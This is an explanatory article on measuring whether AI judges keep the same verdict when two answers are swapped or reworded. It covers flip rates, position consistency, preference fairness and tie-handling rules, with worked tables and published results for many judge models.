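# Measuring whether AI judges stay consistent when answers are swapped or reworded

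## What does it mean for an AI judge to be consistent?

An AI judge is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that compares or grades text, usually written by other language models. Developers rely on judges because human readers are slow and cost money. According to *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), judges now assign benchmark scores, help select training data, supply reward signals for training new models and inform decisions about which models to deploy.

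A judge is consistent if its verdict stays the same when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. The two changes that matter most here are swapping, which puts the same two answers in the opposite order, and paraphrasing, which rewords a text without changing its meaning. Current models often change their verdicts after a swap. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight frontier models pairs of chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, then repeated the comparisons with the answers swapped. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions.

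### Comparing and grading

The two basic forms of judging come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, then decides which answer is better or declares a tie. The paper's prompt labels the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" and asks for a short explanation followed by a single letter, with C for a tie. In single-answer grading, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a score from 1 to 10. Either form can also include a reference solution.

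In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single-answer grading avoids that growth, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected its scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results if someone replaces the judge model.

Some studies forbid ties. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) allowed only "first" or "second" on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat assistants, but added a tie option on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks.

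Swapping requires two answers, so it applies only to pairwise comparison. Rewording also works when the judge scores a single answer. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for stress-testing judges, has one test that rewords the response and another that changes only its layout, for example by adding blank lines or indentation.

### Testing without an answer key

People mostly use AI judges for open-ended questions, which have no list of right answers, so checking a judge against correct verdicts means paying people to supply them. Swapping or rewording the answers avoids this, because the tester only has to know that the two verdicts should match, not what either should be.

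The idea comes from software testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest route through a large network. They proposed running the program again from the destination back to the start. If the links run in both directions, the two distances must be equal, so a mismatch reveals a bug even if the tester doesn't know the true distance. Testers call this kind of known relation between outputs a metamorphic relation.

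Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, express consistency as a rule that if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must also be related in a certain way. For a paraphrase, if x₂ is a rewording of x₁, then f(x₁) = f(x₂), where f is the model. In one of their cases, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and it returned "neutral" for the original text but "entailment" for a paraphrase. We can tell that at least one of those labels is wrong without knowing the correct one. For a swap, the second input has the same two answers in opposite positions, so the second verdict must name the opposite position.

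A broken relation is slightly weaker evidence of error in a judge than in a route-finding program. Two answers can be equally good, and a judge without a tie option still has to pick one. If its pick between them changes after a swap, position or chance decided it, but neither verdict was false in the way a wrong distance is. Zheng and colleagues, for example, tested for position effects on pairs of answers from the same model, GPT-3.5, and warned that even humans could not always tell the two apart.

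Tests that reword answers, unlike tests that swap them, depend on someone's judgment, often a language model's, that the meaning hasn't changed. Cho and colleagues checked 937 reported violations by hand and found many false alarms. Whether a change should affect the score also depends on the criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao point out that formatting may be irrelevant to faithfulness (whether a text sticks to its source) but directly relevant to professionalism. They also separate tests in which the score should stay the same from tests in which it should move in a known direction. For instance, extra relevant detail should lower a concision score and can raise a coverage score. Only the first type tests consistency in the sense used here.

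### From slots to answers

A pairwise judge outputs the slot of the answer it prefers, so comparing its choices across a swap means matching each slot to the answer it held. Suppose answer X is in slot A and answer Y is in slot B, and then they are swapped. A judge that returns "A" both times appears consistent but has switched from X to Y, while one that returns "A" and then "B" has chosen X both times.

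Zheng and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4 judged two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. GPT-4 judged the pair in both orders, and each time it preferred the answer that came first and described it as more detailed. The study's default prompt already included an instruction to avoid position biases.

The remedy is to translate each slot verdict into the answer that occupied the slot. The result is a relabelled verdict, and a flip is a relabelled verdict that differs between the original and the changed input. With no ties there are four possible cases:

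| Original run (X in A, Y in B) | Swapped run (Y in A, X in B) | Relabelled verdicts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | X, then X | Same |
| B | A | Y, then Y | Same |
| A | A | X, then Y | Flip |
| B | B | Y, then X | Flip |

Ai and colleagues get the same result with a rule on the letters. When the answers are swapped, A must become B, B must become A, and a tie must remain a tie.

Numerical verdicts also need care, because papers code them differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) maps the verdicts from both orders back to the original responses and codes each as −1, 0 or +1, so a consistent judge produces the same number twice. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ties the score to the order of the pair, so a perfectly consistent judge gives opposite scores when the order is reversed. Applying one paper's formula to the other's data would make a consistent judge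 look inconsistent.

Swapping two answers leaves the labels in place, so a judge that favours the first position and a judge that favours the label "Assistant A" can produce identical results. Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants to tell these two biases apart and found that one early model, Claude-v1, tended to favour the label.

### The table of verdicts

Suppose a researcher has 200 questions, each with an answer X from one system and an answer Y from another. The judge compares every pair twice, first with X in the first slot and then with Y in the first slot, and it may not declare a tie. The results are:

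- X wins both times: 90 pairs.
- Y wins both times: 70 pairs.
- The first slot wins both times: 28 pairs.
- The second slot wins both times: 12 pairs.

A contingency table counts the items that received each pair of verdicts across the two runs. The rows give the relabelled verdict in the original run, and the columns give it in the swapped run.

| | Swapped run: X | Swapped run: Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
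| **Original run: X** | 90 | 28 | 118 |
| **Original run: Y** | 12 | 70 | 82 |
| **Total** | 102 | 98 | 200 |

Pairs with a stable winner are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and flips are in the other two corners. The 28 is at the top right because a judge that picks the first slot both times picks X in the original run and Y in the swapped one. The 12 is at the bottom left because a judge that picks the second slot both times picks Y and then X. If the researcher had tabulated raw letters, the 28 and the 12 would have been on the diagonal and looked like agreement.

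The totals also depend on the order of the answers, which a single run would have hidden. System X beats system Y by 118 to 82 in the original order, but only by 102 to 98 in the swapped order.

This layout assumes that X came first in every original run. Many studies randomise the order instead, and in those studies a pair in the top-right corner could mean that the judge picked the first slot both times or the second slot both times. The pair still counts as a flip, but the researcher needs a record of the order to know which slot the judge favoured.

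In a second hypothetical set of 200 pairs, system X is much stronger than Y. The judge flips exactly as often as before, and in the same directions, but X wins 150 of the stable pairs and Y wins only 10.

| | Swapped run: X | Swapped run: Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original run: X** | 150 | 28 | 178 |
| **Original run: Y** | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| **Total** | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The two tables score the same if we count only flips, but not if we correct for chance agreement, because two unrelated sets of verdicts would match more often if nearly all of them were X.

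The swap does not cause every flip in such a table, because judges also vary between runs on identical input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that roughly one in seven verdicts from the two judges it tested would change on a re-run.

The same table works for paraphrases, with the verdict on the original wording in the rows and the verdict on the new wording in the columns. If the answers keep their slots, no relabelling is needed, and the two flip corners carry no information about slots. They only record whether the rewording moved the verdict from X to Y or from Y to X.

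When the judge may declare a tie, the table grows to three rows and three columns. Shi and colleagues sort every combination of slot verdicts by the direction in which it leans, and their scheme fills the nine cells like this:

| | Swapped run: X | Swapped run: tie | Swapped run: Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original run: X** | Same verdict | First slot, then tie | First slot both times |
| **Original run: tie** | Tie, then second slot | Same verdict | Tie, then first slot |
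| **Original run: Y** | Second slot both times | Second slot, then tie | Same verdict |

Cells above the diagonal show a preference for the first slot, and cells below it show a preference for the second. Two corners are full reversals, as before. The four cells that pair a tie with a win are new, and studies disagree on whether to count them as flips, which is one reason their figures differ.

### Consistent and wrong

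Neither 200-pair table records which answer was actually better. In the first table, X won twice in 90 pairs and Y won twice in 70, and these numbers would be the same whether a panel of experts agreed with all of those verdicts or none of them. A flipped pair is slightly more informative, because if one answer really is better, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

A judge can be consistently wrong. If it prefers some feature of the text, that preference still applies to the same answer after the answers are swapped. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and padded each one with a rephrased copy of its own list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. A judge with a strong enough preference for padding would choose the longer answer in both orders and pass a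 swap test.

Those models date from 2023, and the fault may be weaker in newer ones. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 more recent judges and found almost no correlation between the difference in length between answers and the verdict, though they used a single prompt and caution against generalising. The same reasoning applies to any other preference based on an answer's content, including ones nobody has thought to measure.

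Zheng and colleagues tried to fix position effects by adding three worked examples of good judgments to the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency under swaps from 65.0% to 77.5%. They still kept the prompt without examples as their default, partly because of cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

Measurement theory calls the two properties reliability and validity, and Ludwick and Hsiao apply these terms to judges. Reliability concerns how much results vary when someone repeats the measurement, and validity concerns whether the scores represent what they are supposed to represent. There are several kinds of reliability, and a judge can have one without another. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly on repeated runs while favoring one answer position more strongly than any other judge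 in the study. On a benchmark with objectively correct answers, its chance-corrected agreement with the key was the third lowest of the 21 judges. One would expect these results from a judge that decides many comparisons by position, because it would pick the same answer when a comparison is repeated but often a different one when the answers are swapped.

When a question has no outside answer key, making judges more consistent won't settle disagreements between them. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) had four AI judges compare the same 112 pairs of answers and decide which answer in each pair sounded more like a named expert, such as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Two judges significantly preferred answers based on a model's stereotype of the expert, and the other two showed no difference. Even if each judge's verdicts had stayed the same whenever the answers were swapped, the split would remain,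 and someone who knows the expert's work would still have to decide which pair of judges to believe.

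## How often does the verdict change when the two answers are swapped?

The swap flip rate is the share of items whose relabelled verdict changes when the two answers trade places. Position consistency (PC) is the share whose verdict survives, so the two figures add up to one. In the first 200-pair table, 28 pairs went to whichever answer came first and 12 went to whichever came second:

- Swap flip rate = (28 + 12) / 200 = 0.20, or 20%.
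- PC = (90 + 70) / 200 = 0.80.

A change in win totals only sets a lower limit on the flip rate, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. System X won 118 pairs in one order and 102 in the other, a difference of 8% of the pairs. But 28 verdicts flipped towards Y and 12 towards X, so the verdict changed for 20% of the pairs.

Without a tie option, a judge that always picks the first slot has a flip rate of 1, and a judge that always picks X has a flip rate of 0. A judge that tosses a fair coin has an expected flip rate of 0.5, so a rate well above 0.5 means that position decides many of the verdicts.

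### One share under several names

Zheng and colleagues used "consistency" for the share of verdicts that stay the same after the swap when they tested position effects for MT-Bench. Shi and colleagues call this "position consistency" and credit the measure to Zheng and colleagues. In *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used the share of verdicts that change, called the conflict rate, which Shi and colleagues describe as how often position bias appears across the dataset.

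In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 language models judge one another's advice on personal conflicts. They call the share of verdicts that stay the same after the swap "pairwise positional consistency" and one minus that share "position bias". Norman and colleagues call the share that changes the "position flip rate" and use "position bias" for the distance between one half and the share of wins that go to the answer shown first. In the first 200-pair table, position bias is 0.20 by Zhao's definition and 0.04 by Norman's.

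*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* presents SAGE, a test suite for judges, and uses two names for the flip rate. The "inconsistency rate" is the share of pairs that flip in a set. "Intra-pair instability" is that share calculated for each question, then averaged over questions. The two agree in SAGE because every question has six answers and therefore 15 pairs. If some questions had fewer answers, averaging over questions would give their pairs extra weight.

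| Name | Used by | First 200-pair table |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Zheng and colleagues | 80% |
| Conflict rate | Wang and colleagues | 20% |
| Position consistency | Shi and colleagues | 0.80 |
| Pairwise positional consistency | Zhao and colleagues | 80% |
| Inconsistency rate, intra-pair instability | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | 20%, 0.20 |
| Position flip rate | Norman and colleagues | 0.20 |

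### Lists of three or more answers

Shi and colleagues write position consistency in a form that also covers longer lists:

PC = (1/n) × Σⱼ 1[(C₁ʲ, …, Cₚʲ) ∈ V]

n is the number of questions, p is the number of answers to each question, and C₁ʲ to Cₚʲ are the judge's choices for question j in p different orders. V is the set of choice sequences that give the same verdict in every order. The bracket equals 1 if the judge's sequence is in V and 0 if it isn't. With two answers, V contains "A then B", "B then A" and "tie then tie".

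With three answers, the researcher rotates the list so that each answer appears once in each slot, giving the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. A judge that prefers answer 1 throughout must choose A, then C, then B. Rotation needs only as many runs as there are answers, whereas testing every possible order of ten answers would take more than three million runs. However, rotation tests only three of the six possible orders of three answers, and answer 2 comes directly after answer 1 in every order except 2-3-1.

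Position consistency (PC) scores for pairs and lists can't be compared directly, because a judge is less likely to be consistent on a list by chance. If we ignore ties, a judge that chooses at random is consistent on half of all pairs but on only one in nine lists of three, because all three choices have to match. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's PC fell from 0.76 on pairs to 0.68 on lists of three, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Some of that drop would happen to any imperfect judge.

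### When one of the verdicts is a tie

Suppose the judge in the first example may also declare a tie, and the 200 pairs come out like this:

| | Swapped run: X | Swapped run: tie | Swapped run: Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original run: X** | 80 | 10 | 16 | 106 |
| **Original run: tie** | 6 | 18 | 8 | 32 |
| **Original run: Y** | 6 | 4 | 52 | 62 |
| **Total** | 92 | 32 | 76 | 200 |

Under a strict tie rule, any change of verdict is a flip, including a change between a tie and a win. All six off-diagonal cells count, so the flip rate is 50/200, or 25%. Under a lenient rule, only a full reversal from one answer to the other is a flip. There are 16 + 6 = 22 such pairs, or 11%. A researcher could also discard every pair with a tie in either run, for a flip rate of 22/154, or about 14%.

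Shi and colleagues, Ai and colleagues, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* all apply the strict rule, which follows directly from the idea that a swap shouldn't change anything. Its weakness is that it counts a move from a win to a tie the same as a reversal. If a leaderboard counts a tie as half a win, an answer loses half a point when its win becomes a tie and a whole point when its win becomes a loss. The lenient rule ignores the smaller change.

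A random judge's flip rate also depends on the tie rule. A judge that picks "first", "second" or "tie" with equal probability flips two-thirds of the time under the strict rule but only 22% of the time under the lenient one. So a flip rate of 25% could come from a fairly steady judge under the strict rule, or from one doing no better than chance under the lenient rule. A judge that calls everything a tie never flips under either rule, which is a good reason to publish the share of ties next to the flip rate.

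Readers can't always tell from published figures which tie rule applied, or whether it mattered. Norman and colleagues do not state one. Shi and colleagues contradict themselves about where they allowed ties, reporting the option on DevBench in their main text but on MT-Bench in their appendix. In the appendix, they also calculate that as many as 10 of the 15 judges could disagree with the most common verdict on MT-Bench. That is possible only with three options, since the maximum with two is seven.

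### Strong and weak preferences

Zhao and colleagues did not allow ties. Their judges chose from four verdicts: A is much better, A is better, B is better, or B is much better. They counted a pair of verdicts as consistent if the same answer won in both orders, even if the margin changed.

Two such verdicts can combine in 16 ways. Eight keep the same winner, and four of those also keep the same strength, so requiring an exact match would cut a random judge's consistency from 50% to 25%. Looking only at the winner seems sensible if nothing else is used. But this study's ranking counted a strong vote as three wins, so a change in strength could move a model up or down the ranking without affecting the consistency figure.

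Removing inconsistent verdicts before calculating consistency makes the figure uninformative, because only consistent verdicts remain. When Zhao and colleagues tried this filter, the consistency of every group of judges rose to 100%. They kept all the votes in their main analysis. The filter does give less influence to judges that flip often, which may be desirable.

### One run per order or several

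Many studies run each order only once, although a judge can also give different verdicts on identical input. Running each order several times helps, but the researcher then has to decide how to combine the results.

Suppose a judge sees one pair ten times in each order and picks X in nine of the ten original runs and eight of the ten swapped runs. Matching every original run with every swapped run gives 100 combinations. The verdicts differ in (9 × 2) + (1 × 8) = 26 of them, so the flip rate is 26%. If the researcher instead takes the majority verdict in each order, X wins both times and the flip rate is zero. A single run in each order would have a 26% chance of showing a flip.

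All three methods are valid, but they measure different things. The all-combinations figure estimates how often a user who asks once in each order will get two different verdicts. The majority figure shows how often swapping changes the judge's usual verdict, and it is normally lower because voting removes some of the random variation.

Norman and colleagues ran each item three to five times but do not explain how they combined the runs. They report a flip rate of 0.022 for Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench, which has 350 items. Seven flipped items would give 0.020 and eight would give 0.023, so they either averaged over runs or left some items out.

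### Verdicts that nobody can read

Judges sometimes return text that a program can't extract a verdict from. According to Shi and colleagues, this happens when, for example, the input is too long for the model or the model ignores the required output format. They report the share of failed judgments as an error rate.

On DevBench, Gemini-1.5-flash had a position consistency of 0.92, the highest of the 15 judges in the main comparison, but its error rate was 0.96. DevBench supplied 1,120 pairs, each judged in both orders, so only about 90 of the 2,240 verdicts were readable, enough for at most 45 complete pairs. Shi and colleagues marked the result as invalid. If failures were random, both verdicts would be unreadable in 0.96 × 0.96 = 92% of pairs, and a program that counted two failures as agreement would produce the published 0.92. This may be a coincidence, and Shi and colleagues define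 position consistency over valid evaluations only, which should rule out such an error.

Less extreme error rates are harder to spot. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 25% of its MT-Bench judgments and had a position consistency of 0.69. At that failure rate, between 25% and 50% of pairs are missing at least one verdict, depending on how often both judgments in a pair fail.

There is no neutral way to handle pairs with an unreadable verdict. If 144 of 200 pairs keep their verdict, 36 flip and 20 have at least one unreadable verdict, dropping the 20 gives a flip rate of 36/180, or 20%. Counting them as flips gives 28%, and counting them as consistent gives 18%. Dropping them is the usual choice and is reasonable when there are few of them. However, if long answers cause the failures, dropping those pairs also removes long answers from the test.

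### Flip rates of judges in 2026

Norman and colleagues tested 17 judges in March and April 2026 and published their flip rates. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 and switched off or restricted step-by-step reasoning in models that have it. They used 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, labeled with human preferences. They also used 350 JudgeBench items covering mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, labeled with the objectively correct answer.

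| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.041 | 0.085 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.052 | 0.115 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.074 | 0.146 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.077 | 0.253 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.078 | 0.181 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.088 | 0.188 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.095 | 0.121 |
| GLM-5 | 0.096 | 0.227 |
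| GPT-5.4 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.123 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.127 | 0.380 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.137 | 0.196 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.181 | 0.156 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.189 | 0.367 |
| **Mean as published** | **0.099** | **0.173** |

Most judges flip more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. In ten of the 17 rows, the JudgeBench rate is at least one and a half times the MT-Bench rate, although the paper's text gives the count as seven of 16. The two best judges flipped less often on JudgeBench, each on only seven or eight items. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the ranking of judges with similar rates is not very reliable.

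On JudgeBench, one answer in each pair is correct, so every flip contains exactly one wrong verdict. A judge's error rate over both orders must therefore be at least half its flip rate. For GPT-4o-mini that minimum is 19%. The model disagreed with the answer key on about 32% of items in a separate run, so flipped pairs could account for more than half of its mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 has a minimum of about 1% and disagreed with the key on about 4% of items, so it probably made most of its few mistakes in both orders, where a swap test can't detect them.

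### Similar answers flip more often

The low rates at the top of that table seem hard to reconcile with the much higher ones that Ai and colleagues found. The difference is most likely because their advertisement test used nearly identical answers, which give a judge little reason to prefer one.

SAGE, the benchmark in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six. Each judge compared all 9,750 pairs in both orders, under the strict tie rule and at the model's default temperature.

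| Judge | Flip rate, easy set | Flip rate, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.115 | 0.396 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.573 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 |

All 13 judges in the study flipped more often on the hard set, about 1.7 to 3.5 times as often. The increase doesn't seem to depend on Gemini's writing style, because a judge that scored 0.388 on the hard set scored 0.386 when Qwen3-235B wrote the answers instead. A smaller trial on 1,120 pairs produced flip rates of 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. The rate for Llama3-8B is higher than the 67% expected from a judge choosing among the three verdicts at random.

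Shi and colleagues also found that judges are more consistent when the quality gap between two systems is larger, but some of this correlation is built into their method. They measured the gap by how far one system's win rate was from 50%, and they counted every flipped pair as a tie, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. The gap therefore cannot exceed half the position consistency, so a gap of 0.45 requires a consistency of at least 0.90. SAGE avoids this problem because it sets the difficulty by choosing who writes the answers, before any judge sees them.

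The same study also tried several ways to reduce the flip rate. When a judge wrote one set of criteria per question and used it for every pair, the rate on the hard set fell by 16.1%. Combining the verdicts of three strong judges lowered the rate only slightly on the easy set, from 0.072 for the best single judge to 0.067. Having several copies of a model debate raised the rate in most tests, for example from 0.129 to 0.334 for Qwen3-4B on the easy set.

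### Judges of 2023 and 2024

Older judges changed their verdicts more often, though differences in the tests exaggerate the improvement. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of pairs in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 MT-Bench paper, but had a position consistency of 0.82 when Shi and colleagues used the same benchmark. Zheng and colleagues paired answers from a single model, GPT-3.5, while Shi and colleagues paired answers from 30 models with those of one fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B. The second set would contain many more pairs in which one answer was clearly better. In Shi and colleagues' study, Claude-3.5-Sonnet also scored 0.82 on MT-Bench, while Claude-3-Haiku scored 0.57 there and 0.23 on DevBench.

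Zhao and colleagues tested 20 judges in May 2024 and found consistency rates from 23.5% for Qwen1.5-32B to 74.6% for Claude 3 Opus. The average was 49.2%, about what coin tosses would produce, but the judges weren't necessarily choosing at random, since a judge that favours one slot can fall well below 50% and lower the average. The task was also hard for a swap test, because the judges had to choose between two pieces of advice on an emotional problem and couldn't call a tie. A majority vote of the 20 judges raised consistency to 75.3%, slightly better than the best single judge.

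### Do people flip too?

People also change their verdicts when the answers are swapped, but it is hard to measure how often because they remember what they have already read. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* therefore gave the two orders to different people. Twenty graduate students judged pairs from 50 questions, and their flip rate was 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard set.

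Gemini-2.5-Pro's measured consistency was higher than the students' on both sets, but the comparison is unfair to the students because the model was compared with itself and each student was compared with another person. Two people can disagree about which answer is better even if the order affects neither of them, so 0.332 combines differences in taste with any effect of the swap. It is a useful measure of how stable human labels are, but not of how often one person would change their verdict after a swap.

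Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) included a swap test in *PARIKSHA*, a larger study of 30 models in ten Indian languages. They repeated 10% of their comparisons with the answers reversed, which added about 1,970 comparisons for a total of 21,690. Human annotators and a GPT-4 judge both evaluated every comparison. Swapping only a sample increased the number of comparisons by a tenth, whereas swapping every pair would have doubled it.

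Their human verdicts came from three annotators per comparison. The majority decided, and a three-way disagreement counted as a tie. Majority voting makes people look more consistent than they are individually. If each annotator has an 80% chance of preferring X, with no ties and no effect of order, two single annotators will disagree 32% of the time, but two separate majorities of three will disagree only about 19% of the time. A fair comparison would give the model three votes as well. Watts and colleagues also note that models declare fewer ties than people do, so people have more opportunities to flip under a strict tie rule.

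## Does the judge lean towards the first or the second answer?

A flip rate counts how many verdicts change when the answers are swapped, but not which slot the judge favors. Suppose judges A and B each flip on 40 of the same 200 pairs, a flip rate of 20%. Judge A picks the first slot in both orders for 20 of those 40 pairs and the second slot in both orders for the other 20, so it favors neither slot overall. Judge B picks the first slot in both orders for all 40, so a system's win rate is 20 percentage points higher when its answer comes first.

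A judge's lean is its net preference for one slot across a set of questions. The lean is called primacy if it favours the first answer and recency if it favours a later one. *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines position bias as any statistical dependence between the order of the answers and the verdict over a whole set of questions. The judge with 20 flips each way is inconsistent on 40 pairs, but its win totals don't depend on the order.

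### Counting the flips in each direction

Shi and colleagues call the number of flipped pairs that favour the first slot the primacy count (pcn) and the number that favour the second slot the recency count (rcn). In the first 200-pair table, pcn is 28 and rcn is 12. If the judge may declare a tie, a pair where it picks the first slot and then declares a tie after the swap adds one to pcn, the same as a pair where it picks the first slot both times.

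Before Shi and colleagues, researchers turned these counts into rates in two ways. Some divided each count by the number of pairs, which gives 14% and 6% here. Others divided by the number of flipped pairs, which gives the inconsistent primacy rate (ipr) and the inconsistent recency rate (irr):

- ipr = 28 / 40 = 0.70
- irr = 12 / 40 = 0.30

Shi and colleagues object to both. They argue that dividing by the number of pairs makes the result depend on dataset size, so figures from different datasets aren't comparable. They also argue that ipr and irr ignore stable pairs, which are evidence of fairness. A judge that flips on two pairs out of 200, both towards the first slot, has an ipr of 1.00, the same as a judge that picks the first slot every time.

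### Preference fairness

Their replacement is preference fairness (PF), which combines the counts and the rates into a raw score and then rescales it:

PFraw = (rcn × irr) − (pcn × ipr)

PF = 2 × (PFraw − Smin) / (Smax − Smin) − 1

Smin and Smax are the lowest and highest raw scores the judge could get on the task. The result runs from −1 to +1, with negative scores for primacy and positive scores for recency.

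The raw score is simpler than it looks. Since irr = rcn / (rcn + pcn) and ipr = pcn / (rcn + pcn),

PFraw = (rcn² − pcn²) / (rcn + pcn) = (rcn − pcn)(rcn + pcn) / (rcn + pcn) = rcn − pcn

In the example, 12 × 0.30 − 28 × 0.70 = −16, which is also 12 − 28, because the weighting by ipr and irr cancels out. If nothing flips, ipr and irr are undefined, but subtracting the counts still gives 0, the score that Shi and colleagues say a perfectly consistent judge should have.

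The limits follow from their description of the scale. They reserve −1 for a judge that has a position consistency (PC) of 0 and always favours the first slot, and such a judge has a raw score of −n, where n is the number of pairs. The opposite judge scores +n. With those limits,

PF = (rcn − pcn) / n

and the example gives −16 / 200 = −0.08.

PF is therefore the difference between the two shares that Shi and colleagues criticised, so their objection applies to PF as much as to the older measure. But I think the objection is only partly right, because dividing by n removes the effect of dataset size on the expected value. If a dataset ten times as large produced 280 and 120 flips, the shares would still be 14% and 6%, and PF would still be −0.08. Size does affect precision, and rescaling can't fix that. With ten pairs, a single extra flip moves PF by 0.10.

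The objection to ipr doesn't apply to PF, which gives the judge with only two flips a score of −0.01. However, a PF of 0 could mean no flips or many flips that cancel out, so PF is useful only alongside PC or the flip rate.

Because PF is a simple difference, it can also be calculated for older studies. Zheng and colleagues published the shares for their 80 pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers, once with the default prompt and once with the assistants renamed:

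| Judge and prompt | Favoured first | Favoured second | PF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, default | 30.0% | 5.0% | −0.25 |
| GPT-4, renamed | 28.7% | 5.0% | −0.24 |
| GPT-3.5, default | 50.0% | 1.2% | −0.49 |
| GPT-3.5, renamed | 38.8% | 6.2% | −0.33 |
| Claude-v1, default | 75.0% | 0.0% | −0.75 |
| Claude-v1, renamed | 11.2% | 28.7% | +0.17 |

Renaming the assistants barely affected GPT-4 but reversed Claude-v1's lean. The flip rate alone would have shown only that Claude-v1 became more consistent.

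PF is harder to interpret for lists of three or more answers. Shi and colleagues count a preference for the first answer as primacy and a preference for any later answer as recency. A judge choosing at random from three answers would pick a later one two-thirds of the time, so it would appear to favour recency unless the scaling corrects for this. Three of the four judges they tested on lists had positive scores, including GPT-4o, which scored −0.12 on pairs and +0.18 on lists.

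### The share of wins for the first slot

Another way to measure a lean is to pool the verdicts from both orders and calculate how often the first slot wins. A stable pair gives each slot one win, because the winning answer is first in one run and second in the other. In the first example, the first slot gets 160 wins from the 160 stable pairs and 56 from the 28 primacy pairs, which is 216 wins in 400 verdicts, or 0.54.

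Without ties, the first-slot share is always 0.5 − PF/2. The four measures can be compared on sets of 200 pairs:

| Flips to first / second | Flip rate | ipr | PF | First-slot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 28 / 12 | 20% | 0.70 | −0.08 | 0.540 |
| 40 / 0 | 20% | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.600 |
| 2 / 0 | 1% | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.505 |

The share of verdicts for the first answer measures position bias only if the judge sees every pair in both orders, or if the order is random and the set is large. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of answers on five criteria. Excluding ties, people preferred the answer labelled A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. Without a swap, it's impossible to tell whether people favoured the first position or the A answers were better.

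The formula linking PF to the first-slot share no longer holds when the judge can return ties. In the earlier example with ties, 34 of the 200 pairs lean towards the first slot and 16 towards the second, so PF is −0.09 and the formula gives a share of 0.545. Of the 400 verdicts, the first slot wins 182, the second wins 154, and 64 are ties. The first-slot share is 0.535 if a tie counts as half a win and 0.542 if ties are dropped. If ties stay in the total but count for neither side, the share is 0.455, which is below one half even though the judge favours the first slot.

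### A lean can't be larger than the flip rate

Only pairs whose verdict flips when the answers are swapped contribute to a lean, because stable pairs favour neither position. The difference between rcn and pcn is at most their sum, so the absolute value of PF can't exceed 1 − PC. If there are no ties, the share of verdicts for the first answer differs from 0.5 by at most half the flip rate.

All 48 pairs of scores that Shi and colleagues published are within this limit, and some are right at it. On DevBench, Llama-4-Scout had a PC of 0.12 and a PF of 0.88. These add up to 1, so apart from rounding, every flip went to the second slot. Both scores had a standard deviation of 0.18 across tasks and systems, as they would if one were always 1 minus the other. Claude-3-Haiku came close to the limit on the same benchmark, with a PC of 0.23 and a PF of 0.75. Qwen2.5-7B was also near the limit but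 favored the first slot, with a PC of 0.54 and a PF of −0.45.

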